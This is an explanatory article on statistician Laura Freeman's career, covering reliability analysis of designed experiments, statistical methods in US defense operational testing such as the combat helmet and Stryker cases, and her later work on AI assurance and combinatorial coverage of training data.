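# Laura Freeman: a career in defense testing and AI assurance

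## Training at Virginia Tech and the statistics of reliability

Laura J. Freeman is an American statistician who works on how to test military systems, including those that use AI. She earned a bachelor's in aerospace engineering at Virginia Tech in 2005, followed by a master's in statistics in 2006 and a doctorate in statistics in 2010. In 2010 she also joined the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that runs federally funded research centers, and she became assistant director of the division that supports the Pentagon's operational test office. She returned to Virginia Tech in 2019. When the university formed its National Security Institute in 2021, she took charge of the Intelligent Systems Division, and in June 2022 Virginia Tech announced her appointment as the institute's first deputy director.

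Most of her work starts from a practical shortage. A military test can afford few trials, and a large decision hangs on them.

### Operational tests, designed experiments and reliability

Before the US military buys a new system in quantity, it tests early copies. Engineers run developmental tests to find out whether the design works. In an operational test, the kind of people who will use the system try it out. US law defines an operational test as a "field test, under realistic combat conditions" by typical military users, together with the evaluation of the results, a definition Freeman (2012) quoted to an audience of European statisticians in *Implementing Design and Analysis of Experiments*. Testers ask whether a unit equipped with the system can accomplish its mission (effectiveness) and whether its users can operate the system where they will need it (suitability).

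In 1983, Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to oversee these tests. The President appoints the director, and the Senate confirms the appointment. By law, the director sends reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, which gives the office some independence from the officials running the purchase.

The number of possible test conditions grows faster than test budgets, so testers use design of experiments to choose in advance which combinations to run, and how often to repeat each, to answer a question with a limited number of trials. In one of Freeman's examples, testers want to know how easily sea mines can sense a cargo ship. Three things may matter: the ship's speed, its range, and the status of the degaussing system that reduces its magnetic signature. Two settings of each make eight combinations. If the testers run each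 combination once, they can use all eight results to compare fast with slow, and all eight again for each of the other two comparisons. For the ship, 15 to 30 runs seemed reasonable. Of the seven layouts compared, which had between 8 and 36 runs, the one chosen repeats some points and adds others at the middle and edges of the tested values, where a curved response would show up.

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Total test hours are a poor measure of the evidence for it. Testing one machine for 100 hours and testing ten machines for 10 hours each both yield 100 hours of testing, but Freeman and Dickinson explain in *Test and Evaluation for Reliability* why the two tests differ. The ten short tests miss failures that appear only after long use, while the single long test doesn't show how much machines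 vary.

They also insist on reporting uncertainty. In one example, a system must average 100 hours between failures. A first test of 723 hours with 5 failures gives an average of 144.6 hours, but the 80% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 78 to 297, so the system may still fall short. A later test of 7,052 hours with 49 failures gives almost the same average, 143.9, but its interval of 119 to 175 is entirely above 100, which shows with statistical confidence that the system meets its requirement.

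### Student posts and work for NASA

According to her CV (Freeman, 2022), Freeman was interim director of Virginia Tech's new statistical consulting service, the Laboratory for Interdisciplinary Statistical Analysis, in 2007 and 2008, before she had finished her doctorate. She wrote its strategic plan and first operating policies, directed the daily work of 25 consultants and, with university officials, secured $750,000 to fund its first three years. She also taught statistics to classes of more than a hundred engineering students and built the department's first web-based version of that course.

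Her research already dealt with cases where few failures had been observed. Risk managers often have to make decisions from such limited data, and *Technical Report on the Evaluation of Median Rank Regression and Maximum Likelihood*, by Olteanu and Freeman, examines two ways of fitting a lifetime distribution to it. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable, has the better properties in large samples, but how well it performs in small samples was an open question.

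From 2008 to 2010 she worked with NASA's engineering safety center as a consultant. She designed experiments and documented analysis methods for calibrating large solid rocket motors for Ares I, a crew-launch rocket then in development. She also designed fatigue tests for carbon-fiber strands.

Such strands wrap the outside of lightweight pressure vessels. Engineers had seen strands burst in the laboratory but never in use, and they wanted a model to predict the time to failure under ordinary conditions. Because waiting for ordinary failures would take far too long, engineers usually run an accelerated life test. They raise the stress, the temperature or both until items fail within the time available, fit a model, and project back to normal use. The projection is the weak point, because too harsh a setting can cause a kind of failure that would never occur in service.

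In *Accelerated Life Testing Tutorial with NASA and DOD Applications* (2011), Freeman set out a plan to test 80 strands at four combinations of stress and temperature. The plan put 25 strands at the lowest stress, where she expected four or five failures in a week, and 15 at the highest, where she expected about nine. This split follows advice from William Meeker and Luis Escobar, who wrote a 1998 textbook on reliability data, to put more units at the gentler settings, which are closest to normal use and yield the fewest failures.

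### The dissertation: stands and capacitors

G. Geoffrey Vining chaired Freeman's doctoral committee, which also included Yili Hong, later her co-author on the reliability of AI systems. In *Statistical Methods for Reliability Data from Designed Experiments*, Freeman (2010) started from the observation that experts in reliability, who work with lifetime data, and experts in experimental design rarely know each other's field. As a result, almost every available method assumed the simplest layout, a completely randomized design, in which each item receives its test condition independently of every other.

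Lifetimes are awkward data to begin with. They do not follow the bell curve that textbook experiments assume, and engineers most often describe them with the Weibull distribution, under which the probability that an item has failed by time $t$ is

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/\eta)^{\beta}}.$$

The scale $\eta$ is the time by which about 63% of items have failed. The shape $\beta$ describes how the risk of failure changes with age. The risk falls if $\beta$ is below 1, as with early defects, stays constant if it is 1, and rises if it is above 1, as things wear out. Most tests stop before everything has failed, so some lifetimes are censored, meaning the analyst knows only that the item lasted at least until the test ended. Censored lifetimes are easy to include in maximum likelihood estimation. An item that fails at time $t$ contributes the probability density at $t$ to the likelihood, and an item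 still working at $t$ when the test ends contributes $1 - F(t)$, the probability of lasting that long.

Freeman and Vining used a data set that reliability engineers knew well to show that the deeper problem comes from the layout of the test. In 1959 the statistician Marvin Zelen published an experiment on glass capacitors. According to SMRD's *zelencap* (2020), the documentation for a copy of the data, the experiment tested eight capacitors at each combination of temperature and voltage, all higher than usual, and stopped testing each group at its fourth failure. There were two temperatures and four voltages, so the test had eight groups and 64 capacitors, of which 32 failed.

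Meeker and Escobar had analyzed these data as 64 independent results. Vining, Freeman and Kensler (2015), in *An Overview of Designing Experiments for Reliability Data*, object that Zelen set the temperature and voltage for a whole test stand, so capacitors on the same stand could not receive different treatments. The stand is therefore the experimental unit, the thing to which the tester applies a treatment, and the capacitors on it are sub-samples. If one stand's heater runs slightly hot, all eight of its capacitors tend to fail early, and those failures look like strong evidence about the treatment. On this view the experiment has eight units and no replication, since no two stands had the same treatment. The objection depends on how Zelen ran the test, and the chapter's evidence for this is his remark that the components were "simultaneously placed on test".

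Freeman and Vining published their first remedy in the *Journal of Quality Technology* in 2010. It has two stages.

In the first, each stand $i$ gets its own Weibull distribution, with its own scale $\eta_i$ and a shape $\beta$ common to all stands. The common shape expresses an assumption that the capacitors fail by the same mechanism everywhere and that heat and voltage only speed it up or slow it down. Maximum likelihood gives $\hat\beta = 3.62$, a wear-out pattern. Each scale then follows from

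$$\hat\eta_i = \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{8} t_{ij}^{\,\hat\beta}\right)^{1/\hat\beta},$$

where the 4 counts the failures and each of the four survivors enters at the time when the test stopped. The failure times below are those in SAS's *Regression Model with Two Independent Variables*, a worked example in a software manual, and the last column applies the formula to them.

| Temperature (°C) | Voltage | Failure times (hours) | Estimated scale (hours) |
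|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 200 | 439, 904, 1092, 1105 | 1,262 |
| 170 | 250 | 572, 690, 904, 1090 | 1,208 |
| 170 | 300 | 315, 315, 439, 628 | 684 |
| 170 | 350 | 258, 258, 347, 588 | 634 |
| 180 | 200 | 959, 1065, 1065, 1087 | 1,293 |
| 180 | 250 | 216, 315, 455, 473 | 533 |
| 180 | 300 | 241, 315, 332, 380 | 431 |
| 180 | 350 | 241, 241, 435, 455 | 510 |

The second stage throws away the individual capacitors and runs a regression on the eight scales, in logarithms:

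$$\log \hat\eta_i = \theta_0 + \theta_1\,\text{temperature}_i + \theta_2\,\text{voltage}_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

The method gives more weight to stands whose scale is better known, but here all eight scales are known about equally well, so ordinary least squares gives practically the same answer. Ten extra degrees lower the log scale by 0.37, which shortens life by about 31%. The standard error of that figure, estimated from the scatter of the stands around the fitted line, is 0.18, so the effect is about twice its standard error. Eight stands and three fitted coefficients leave five degrees of freedom, so an effect must be at least 2.57 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. The voltage effect meets that threshold, with a ratio of about 3.4, but the temperature effect does not.

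Temperature becomes statistically significant if the analyst counts capacitors instead of stands. The model then includes no differences between stands beyond those due to treatment, and the standard error for the same ten degrees falls to about 0.13. This analysis treats the experiment as having 64 independent results when it had eight.

Temperature may still matter despite the corrected result, because a 31% shorter life is a large effect and eight stands are too few to separate it from chance. The table also shows that at 180 degrees, the capacitors at 350 volts oddly appear to have outlasted those at 300, and no analysis can resolve why. This could be chance variation between the two stands, or the straight-line model could be wrong. A second stand at each combination of temperature and voltage would have helped to tell which, but extra capacitors on the same stands would not.

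### Strengths and limits of the method

Engineers could run the two-stage method in software they already had, which was much of its appeal. In simulations by Jennifer Kensler, a later doctoral student at Virginia Tech, it also kept the rate of false alarms (treatments declared effective when they do nothing) close to the intended level. The analysis that treats items as independent produced false alarms so often that Vining and colleagues conclude its results were invalid in many cases.

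The shape estimate was less satisfactory. Analyses that count capacitors separately give a $\beta$ of about 2.75 (2.76 in SAS, with an extra term in the model), well below 3.62. The two-stage method also provides no confidence interval for quantities such as the time by which 10% of items will have failed, which is often what a reliability engineer most wants to know.

Freeman and Vining's second method, published in 2013, fits everything at once. It keeps the Weibull distribution within stands and writes the log scale of each stand as

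$$\log \eta_i = \mathbf{x}_i^{T}\boldsymbol{\theta} + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \sigma_u^2),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i$ holds the stand's temperature and voltage and $u_i$ is a random shift shared by every capacitor on it. Since nobody observes $u_i$, the likelihood has to average over all its possible values. That integral has no neat solution, so they replaced it with a weighted sum at 20 chosen points, a technique called Gauss-Hermite quadrature.

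On Zelen's data, the joint method gives standard errors close to those of the two-stage analysis, so the conclusion about overstated evidence still holds. Its shape estimate, however, is close to the traditional one, which led Vining and colleagues to suspect that the two-stage estimate of 3.62 was biased. The joint method makes intervals for percentiles possible but requires more computation. It still estimates $\sigma_u$, the variation between stands, poorly because realistic reliability experiments have so few stands.

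Others at Virginia Tech extended the approach. Kensler studied experiments whose items come from different production batches, work that Hill, Montgomery and colleagues describe in *Science of Test Research Consortium* as an extension of the 2010 paper. With Freeman and Vining, she applied the two-stage method to battery lifetimes and found that temperature had a clear effect. In her simulations, the method again kept false alarms under control, but it missed real effects too often when $\beta$ was small and only a few items had failed. Rebecca Dickinson studied split-plot experiments, in which some conditions are much harder to change than others, and published on them with Freeman, Kensler and Vining in 2019.

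Freeman later treated the subject at book length in a textbook written with Steven Rigdon, Rong Pan and Douglas Montgomery. In January 2022, two months before Wiley was expected to release it, she listed it in her CV as *Design of Experiments for Reliability Analysis*. This pre-publication title joins the two specialties she had found so far apart in 2010. Montgomery's background was in experimental design, and his textbook on experiments had supplied the battery data that Kensler adapted. All four later served on the committee for Taylor's (2023) Arizona State University dissertation, *Design of Experiments and Reliability Growth on Repairable Systems*, which is about machines that crews fix and return to service.

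## Statistical testing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, 2010-2019

In 2010 Freeman worked briefly as a statistician at the contractor Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), where she gave technical advice to DOT&E. She joined IDA the same year, and DOT&E remained her main customer.

According to her CV, Freeman was a research staff member at IDA until 2012 and then led two tasks, test science research and test science applications, for which DOT&E provided $2.5 million and $6.3 million between 2012 and 2017. From 2014 until she left in 2019, she was an assistant director of IDA's Operational Evaluation Division. She built a team of statisticians, psychologists and engineers there, and in 2017 IDA gave her its Andrew J. Goodpaster Award for Excellence in Research.

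She also served as acting senior technical advisor to the director of DOT&E. Her CV dates this post to 2017-2018, but her university biography, Virginia Tech National Security Institute's *Laura Freeman*, gives only 2018. The advisor reviewed the test strategies, plans and reports for every system the office oversaw, and advised its staff on technical questions. The office had 320 programs on its oversight list in April 2014.

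### Stating the risks of a test in advance

The 1998 National Research Council report *Upgrading Statistical Methods for Testing and Evaluation* concluded that defense testers were not taking full advantage of modern statistics. DOT&E issued guidance on designed experiments in 2010, the year Freeman joined the institute. She and Catherine Warner, the office's science advisor, later described the older test methods in *Informing the Warfighter* (2018), published in the statistics magazine *Chance*. Testers might stage a single combat scenario, change one condition at a time, repeat the one condition named in the requirement, or let users operate freely in uncontrolled conditions. Such tests were realistic but usually could not show how conditions combined to affect the results.

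Freeman wanted each plan to name its factors (the conditions to vary) and to state two probabilities, confidence and power, before anyone spent money on trials. At 90% confidence, a test has at most a 10% chance of leading the analyst to a false conclusion, such as that a system meets a standard when it doesn't. Power is the chance that the test will detect a real difference of a stated size. With a fixed number of trials, raising confidence lowers power. A planner who has set both can work out how many trials the test needs.

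A missile program shows how this changes an argument about budgets. The Navy was considering halving the number of Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles it would fire in testing. The smaller test would have left out some ranges and angles of attack. A computer simulation could cover those, but only if the live shots were numerous enough to expose a bad simulation. The test team planned to compare the two with Fisher's combined probability test. Each live shot $i$ gets a value $p_i$, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the simulation is right, and the analyst computes

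$$X = -2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i .$$

If the simulation is right, $X$ follows a known distribution (chi-squared with $2n$ degrees of freedom), so several mildly surprising shots can add up to strong evidence against the simulation. The team calculated that half the shots would give too little statistical power and concluded that the Navy should not cut the test.

The same thinking applies after the test. Freeman and Warner describe a system that tracks moving targets, tested by day and night against small and large, slow and fast targets. A logistic regression, which models the probability of success under each combination of conditions, showed that the system performed poorly against large, fast targets at night. This was its main weakness, and averages had hidden it.

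Freeman also helped design a laboratory test for submarine sonar. George Khoury, Justace Clutter and V. Bram Lillard describe it in the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Test and Evaluation* (2015), a collection Freeman edited with Lillard. The Navy released new sonar software every other year, but a decade of tests at sea had never shown a statistically significant improvement. In those tests, no two versions were tested against the same target in the same water. In the laboratory, sailors watched recordings of real encounters, and testers could replay each recording on both versions. The design had 120 runs, 72 on the new software and 48 on the old. Because changing versions took about 12 hours, the testers grouped the runs so that they could switch less often.

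If a sailor missed the submarine, the analysts treated the time as censored, as in the capacitor experiment. They modeled the logarithm of detection time and estimated a software coefficient of 0.307. The two versions were coded as +1 and −1, so the switch multiplies the median time by $e^{-0.614} \approx 0.54$, a 46% reduction. This was the first significant improvement seen in operational testing of the system.

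The effect is large enough to be persuasive, but the estimate may be less precise than stated. Each sailor reviewed up to six recordings, and many sailors saw the same recording. The published model includes a score for each sailor's proficiency but no random term for other differences between sailors or recordings. Freeman had warned about this kind of omission in her dissertation.

In DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report*, director Michael Gilmore wrote that all the services' operational test agencies were using designed experiments to some degree, but that regression and similar analyses were still far from widespread. He called the use of a single overall average "unfortunately common."

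### Combat helmets

Before a manufacturer can start producing a helmet, testers shoot samples of it with 9 mm bullets. Under the Army's old plan, they fired five shots at each of four large helmets, and the design passed if no bullet went through. DOT&E replaced this with 240 shots at 48 helmets in four sizes, and allowed up to 17 penetrations. In June 2012, Representative Louise Slaughter complained to the Secretary of Defense of "an unacceptably high risk" to soldiers. DOT&E then asked for an outside review, which the National Research Council published in 2014 as *Review of Department of Defense Test Protocols for Combat Helmets*.

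Gilmore's defense was that the two plans met essentially the same standard, known as 90/90. A helmet that stops only 90% of shots must have at least a 90% chance of failing the test. If no penetrations are allowed, such a helmet passes $n$ independent shots with probability $0.9^n$:

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.122, \qquad 0.9^{21} \approx 0.109, \qquad 0.9^{22} \approx 0.098.$$

So 22 clean shots are the fewest that demonstrate 90% reliability with 90% confidence, and the Army's 20 fell just short. If the plan allows up to $c$ penetrations and each shot penetrates with probability $\theta$, the chance of passing is

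$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{n}{k}\,\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}.$$

For 240 shots and $\theta = 0.1$, the largest $c$ that keeps this below 10% is 17. Gilmore was therefore right about the standard, but the standard was too low, because helmets already stopped far more than 90% of shots. The National Research Council committee had records of 7 penetrations in 12,147 shots, about one in 1,700, and used a penetration probability of 0.5% as a cautious benchmark for current production.

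The formula gives the following chances of passing. The last row covers only the overall limit in a later DOT&E plan, which was developed with IDA's analysis.

| Plan | θ = 0.5% | θ = 2% | θ = 5% | θ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army's old plan: 0 in 20 | 90% | 67% | 36% | 12% |
| DOT&E's first plan: 17 in 240 | about 100% | about 100% | 95% | 8% |
| Army's 2012 change: 0 in 22, then 17 in 218 | 90% | 64% | 31% | 2% |
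| DOT&E's later plan: 3 in 240 | 97% | 29% | 0.2% | about 0% |

A helmet ten times worse than the benchmark would have passed DOT&E's first plan 95% of the time, and the committee feared that manufacturers would have little reason to maintain quality. It still supported the larger test, which measures penetration more precisely and covers more sizes and conditions. The Army's two-stage change restored a strict first round but would reject one good design in ten.

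Good designs pass more often under the later plan than under the Army's original, and bad ones almost never pass, though the later plan takes twelve times as many shots. Hester and Freeman (2014) explained the later plan's extra limits in *Applying Risk Analysis to Acceptance Testing of Combat Helmets*. Of the three permitted penetrations, no more than two may occur in any one helmet size, any one environment (room temperature, heat, cold or seawater) or any one of the five places the testers aim at. A uniformly good helmet rarely exceeds one of these limits by chance, so exceeding one points to the condition responsible.

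A design with one bad size can still pass the test. If 5% of shots went through one size and none went through the other three, the design would pass about 42% of the time, because 60 shots are too few to detect the problem reliably. The committee had recommended a separate test plan for each size, which would address this if each plan were large enough.

Freeman and the National Research Council committee also disagreed about how to score dents. A helmet can stop a bullet and still strike the wearer's head as it deforms, so testers measure the depth of the dent in clay behind it. The committee wanted each dent scored as over or under the limit, because using the measured depths assumes that they follow a bell curve. Hester and Freeman preferred to use the measured depths. Under their method, the tester averages the depths of 12 dents for each helmet size and shot location, adds $k$ standard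 deviations, and checks that the total is under the limit. If all 240 shots are used to estimate the standard deviation, $k$ falls from 1.97 to 1.67 at the same 90/90 standard, which makes it easier for a good helmet to pass.

The case for analyzing measured dent depth instead of counting passes and failures is strongest when testers need a result for every combination of helmet size and shot location. Twelve passes in twelve shots can demonstrate only about 82% reliability with 90% confidence. Counting is safer when there are enough shots, because it doesn't require an assumption about the shape of the curve. Statistical analysis could not determine the right depth limit, because nobody had medical data linking dent depth to brain injury.

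The services wanted to know the speed at which half of the fragments would go through the target. Testers traditionally raised or lowered the speed after each shot and averaged selected results, often discarding the rest. Freeman and her IDA colleagues simulated six published procedures and described the results in *Test and Evaluation*. Fitting a curve to all the shots by maximum likelihood gave as good an estimate as the traditional method from fewer shots on average, regardless of which procedure was used to choose the speeds.

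### Combining tests of the Stryker

Each shot at a helmet produces a data point, but a reliability test may produce almost no failures. The Army's Stryker armored vehicles had to average at least 1,000 miles between failures serious enough to end a mission. Testers usually estimated this average separately for each variant, dividing the miles driven in the operational test by the number of failures. Six command vehicles had one failure between them, which gave an estimate of 8,494 miles, although no single vehicle had driven more than 2,000. The medical evacuation variant had no failures, so the formula gave no estimate.

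Kassie Fronczyk, Rebecca Dickinson and Freeman proposed in *Test and Evaluation* to use the developmental test as well, and to let eight variants built on a common chassis inform one another. Their approach was Bayesian: it starts with a distribution of plausible values and revises it with data. In simplified form, the miles between failures for variant $i$ follow

$$t_{\text{dev}} \sim \text{Exp}(\lambda_i), \qquad t_{\text{op}} \sim \text{Exp}(\lambda_i/\eta), \qquad \lambda_i \sim \text{Gamma}(a,b).$$

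Here $\lambda_i$ is the variant's failure rate per mile in developmental testing. The shared gamma distribution pulls the estimated rates of poorly measured variants toward those of the rest of the family. The factor $\eta$, between 0 and 1, represents a drop in reliability from the developmental to the operational test that is the same for all variants.

The command vehicle's estimate became more believable, since developmental testing had put it below 2,200 miles. Intervals narrowed for the variants with few failures, and there was now an estimate for the medical vehicle. Most of these gains came from combining the data, and an ordinary regression on the same tests also produced them, except for the medical vehicle's estimate.

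Some of the added certainty comes from the model's assumptions. Because $\eta$ cannot exceed 1, the model cannot estimate that vehicles did better in the operational test, whatever the data. This is reasonable for a design that had not changed much, but it would be wrong for one that engineers had substantially improved between tests. In a second, invented example with four vehicles and three test phases, the model showed reliability growth in all four, while the usual analysis showed it in two. The three researchers acknowledged that their model assumed growth, so this result is not evidence that growth occurred.

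### The F-35 test concept

The F-35 fighter had far more possible test conditions than anyone could cover. It comes in three variants and has to attack ground targets, fight other aircraft, suppress air defenses and support rescues, by day and night and against many threats. Freeman co-wrote a 2018 IDA document on the concept for testing the aircraft's mission effectiveness. *Informing the Warfighter*, published before the operational test, gives the public account of that concept.

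The planners set a measurable outcome for each of nine mission areas and chose factors that might affect it, such as the type of ground threat and the number of enemy aircraft. They divided the range of threats into categories and assigned each to the missions where it mattered most. They also treated the aircraft variant as a factor, so that results from one variant could help them judge another. The plan needed 110 trials and fewer flights than earlier aircraft tests would have required.

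That averages about 12 trials for each mission area, too few to study many factors separately in each one. The plan therefore relied on applying results from some missions to others. For example, only two areas included moving ground targets, and the planners expected to use the radar's performance in those areas to judge how it would perform in others. The account supports the claim that the plan covered the missions efficiently, but it does not establish how accurate those inferences would be.

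### Whether testing delays programs

Program managers work to a schedule and a budget, while DOT&E can insist on ships, targets and trials that take months to arrange. GAO, which audits for Congress, described the resulting tension between managers and operational testers but found it generally manageable. Service officials named significant disputes in fewer than 10% of the programs under DOT&E's oversight since fiscal 2010.

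The stronger complaint was that demanding tests delayed weapons that troops needed. Freeman and two colleagues wrote an IDA document called *Reasons Behind Program Delays* in 2014, and DOT&E published a briefing with the same title that August. According to the trade publication Inside Defense, the briefing could help DOT&E's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over the office's independence.

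DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) covers 115 programs that ran at least six months late and had a full-rate production decision after 2000. Gilmore summarized its argument in the annual report as "fixing, not testing, delays programs". Most of the programs had several causes of delay. Problems in conducting the test, such as a missing target or faulty instruments, contributed to delays in 26 programs and were never the only cause. Testing uncovered performance problems in 87 programs. Funding, scheduling or management problems affected 72, and manufacturing, software or integration problems affected 61.

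The Patriot PAC-3 missile system, for example, missed some of its key requirements in a 2002 operational test. The Army put off the full-rate production decision, by at least 15 years according to the 2014 count, but kept buying missiles in the meantime. It would be odd to blame testing for this delay, since the shortcomings existed whether or not anyone measured them.

The counts are good evidence that badly run tests are seldom the main cause of a long delay. They are weaker evidence about how testing in general affects schedules, because the study included only delayed programs and cannot show whether heavily tested programs are more likely to run late. Critics can also point out that 16 of the Navy's 43 programs had trouble conducting tests, often because ships or targets were unavailable.

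DOT&E also overstated its statistical evidence on the length of delays. It wrote that performance problems found in testing significantly affected how long a delay lasted, and suggested 0.10 as a guide for significance. But its regression gave a p-value of 0.11 for problems found in operational tests and more than 0.30 for those found in developmental tests. (A p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if there were none.) Manufacturing, software and integration problems had the clearest link to the length of delays, with a p-value of 0.001.

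Operational tests may be worth the time they take because of the problems they find. Freeman and Warner cite a helicopter-borne laser for finding sea mines. It performed acceptably in clear water off Florida but did far worse than the Navy had predicted in murky water like that of the Persian Gulf. Freeman and her IDA colleagues wrote two papers, both called *Problem Discovery in Operational Testing*, in 2015 and 2016 to see how common such surprises were. DOT&E's annual reports contain similar surveys, which probably draw on the same work.

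In DOT&E's fiscal 2014 survey, *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, 33 of 48 programs had significant problems in operational testing, and 18 had problems nobody had seen before. DOT&E then counted tests instead of programs and found new problems in 29 of 75 for fiscal 2015 and 30 of 83 for fiscal 2016. The share with new problems stayed between 36% and 39% in all three years, which suggests that operational tests do more than confirm what engineers already know.

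Many of these discoveries came later than they needed to. In fiscal 2014, only 11 of the 27 new problems could not have been found before the operational test. In fiscal 2016, DOT&E judged that developmental testing should have caught 35 of the 49 new problems. That year, 130 of the 179 significant problems were already known when the operational test began. The surveys support keeping operational tests, but also testing more thoroughly and fixing faults earlier, when changes are cheaper.

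DOT&E funded IDA's work and had an interest in the results, since these studies assessed the value of its own work. Defense Industry Daily called the conclusion about delays "self-protective", while agreeing that it was true "as long as you test the right things". The briefing includes a page on each of the 115 programs, so outsiders can check the facts of a case. But the side that the findings favored classified the causes, and a study by an organization without that tie would carry more weight.

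Freeman's last IDA projects concerned the timing of tests. In 2018 and 2019 she led work on test reform for the Defense Department's Chief Management Officer, with $315,000 in funding. She lists reports from 2019 on combining developmental and operational testing, reusing test data, and a plan to "shift left", or move tests earlier in development.

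## Research on testing and assuring AI

After Freeman returned to Virginia Tech in 2019, much of her research turned to systems that learn from data. In *Test and Evaluation for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), she argued that machine learning poses many problems for the usual methods of defense testing. As AI takes over decisions at various levels, testers need to be confident that those decisions are testable, repeatable and auditable. They also need to know how the system can fail and how to limit the harm. She used the term AI assurance for certifying that an algorithm works as intended and has no vulnerabilities, deliberate or accidental, in either the data or the algorithm. Test and evaluation would provide the process for that certification.

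Testing cannot literally do that, because a finite number of trials can reveal a vulnerability but cannot prove that none exists. Most of her later work has the more modest aim of finding the limits of the evidence for a system.

### Systems that change after delivery

*Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021), which Freeman wrote with eight others, gives the fullest account of which testing assumptions fail. It starts from the "Vee" model of engineering, in which engineers divide a system into parts, writing requirements and planning tests at each level, then build and test the parts and finally the whole. The model assumes that engineers can list every requirement in advance and trace it to particular parts. It allows for repairs after delivery, but not for a system that changes its own behavior.

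All of these assumptions fail for the paper's example, a network of satellites that learn and cooperate. Nobody can list in advance everything an adversary might do. Different groups of satellites can carry out the same task, so a requirement may not belong to any particular part. The software also keeps changing as the satellites learn.

The framework therefore extends testing into operation. Operators would test again after each software update, check periodically for wear, and make sure the satellites were learning the right actions. The results would feed back into the deployed system and the next design.

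It also spreads a limited budget across levels, with many cheap tests of the parts and a few realistic tests of the whole. If the satellites watched shipping, for example, testers would first run the software that assigns their tasks in simulation, adding unusual ships to historical traffic and running extra tests where the results were most uncertain. Next, they would feed simulated sensor data to real satellite hardware in a laboratory. Finally, ground crews would operate the deployed network, with each crew working through several scenarios so that analysts could separate differences between crews from differences between scenarios.

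The framework is a plan for a hypothetical system and includes no test results. It saves money by assuming that parts that passed their own tests will work as expected in the whole system, but the paper leaves open whether tests of the parts can predict mission success. This is a large gap because, according to the paper, new behavior is expected to emerge when agents interact. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites the framework.

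### The 2021 survey and the case for adoption

In *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (2021), Batarseh, Freeman and Huang looked for existing methods in work published from 1985 to 2021. They searched for the terms assurance, validation, verification and testing across subfields of AI from expert systems to deep learning. They defined assurance more broadly than Freeman had in 2020, as a process that engineers apply at every stage of an AI system's life. It should ensure that the system's outcomes are valid, verified, data-driven, trustworthy, explainable to a layman and ethical in their setting. It should also ensure that the system is unbiased in its learning and fair to its users, although several of the qualities in this definition have no agreed measure.

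The search found more than 200 papers with relevant methods. The survey scored each from 0 to 10, with one point for each of ten features, such as a formal method, a data set or a real-world application. Two of the ten points go to papers whose authors declare success. A third, labeled "mentioned limitations", goes to methods with no obvious limitations. A paper that declares success and discloses few limitations could therefore score three points higher than a more candid one. The scores help sort the literature, but they are poor evidence that a method works.

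Batarseh and colleagues also expected the recent growth in assurance research to continue, but none of their 11 trend lines is statistically significant (the lowest p-value is 0.15).

The gaps the survey identified don't depend on the scores. It found many papers on explainability but few with substantial formal methods for fair, safe, transparent or trustworthy AI. Many methods came from ordinary software testing and were inadequate for systems that learn and relearn. Developers often left validation until the end. The survey recommended designing each method for a particular subfield, domain and goal, and checking the quality of the data as well as the outcomes. Batarseh and Freeman later edited a book on the subject, *AI Assurance* (2022).

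*Enabling Artificial Intelligence Adoption through Assurance*, a 2021 paper that Freeman co-wrote, argues that people will adopt AI widely only if assurance gives them evidence that they can trust it. This is reasonable, since a buyer who can't tell good systems from bad ones has grounds to refuse both.

An organization that wants adoption may look for evidence that favors approval. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has its own head of testing, a post Jon Elliott held in 2022. *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (Elliott, 2022) gives the office's mission as accelerating the department's adoption of data, analytics and AI. DOT&E is more independent, but speed matters there too. *Digital Engineering for Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, 2023), a set of slides on a project for DOT&E, lists "speed to fielding" as an area of emphasis.

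Neither document shows that anyone lowered a standard, and a faster test can be just as strict. The best protection against lowered standards is to decide in advance which results would count as failure. The helmet test plans that Freeman studied at IDA set a maximum number of penetrations. The survey's definition of assurance has no comparable limit, so an evaluator who stood to gain from a system's approval could easily judge it trustworthy.

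### Combinatorial coverage

Testers of conventional software often measure how much of the code their tests have run. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024), a poster that Freeman co-wrote, explains that this doesn't suit neural networks because tests can run all of the code and still reveal nothing about how the network responds to a rare input. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed measuring the data instead, by counting the combinations of conditions in a data set.

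Suppose a model is trained on urban-day-clear, urban-night-clear and desert-day-rain scenes. Place, time and weather have two values each, which makes 12 possible pairs of values. The training scenes contain 8 of them, but not desert-night, desert-clear, urban-rain or night-rain. The model is then given a desert-night-rain scene. Desert, night and rain each appear in the training scenes, so checking one condition at a time would find nothing new. But two of the scene's three pairs, desert-night and night-rain, are missing from the training scenes.

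Two measures express this. For combinations of $t$ values,

$$CC_t(D)=\frac{|D_t|}{|U_t|}, \qquad SDCC_t(T\setminus S)=\frac{|T_t\setminus S_t|}{|T_t|}.$$

The first is combinatorial coverage, the share of all possible combinations $U_t$ that appear in data set $D$. In the example it is 8/12. The second is set difference combinatorial coverage, the share of combinations in the data $T$ that the model will be used on that are absent from the training data $S$. For the desert-night-rain scene it is 2/3.

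The 2021 paper tested the idea with models that classified satellite images by whether they contained a plane. It used 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. A model trained on the southern images was less accurate on the northern ones, but a model trained on the northern images lost no accuracy on the southern ones, even though it had about half as many training images.

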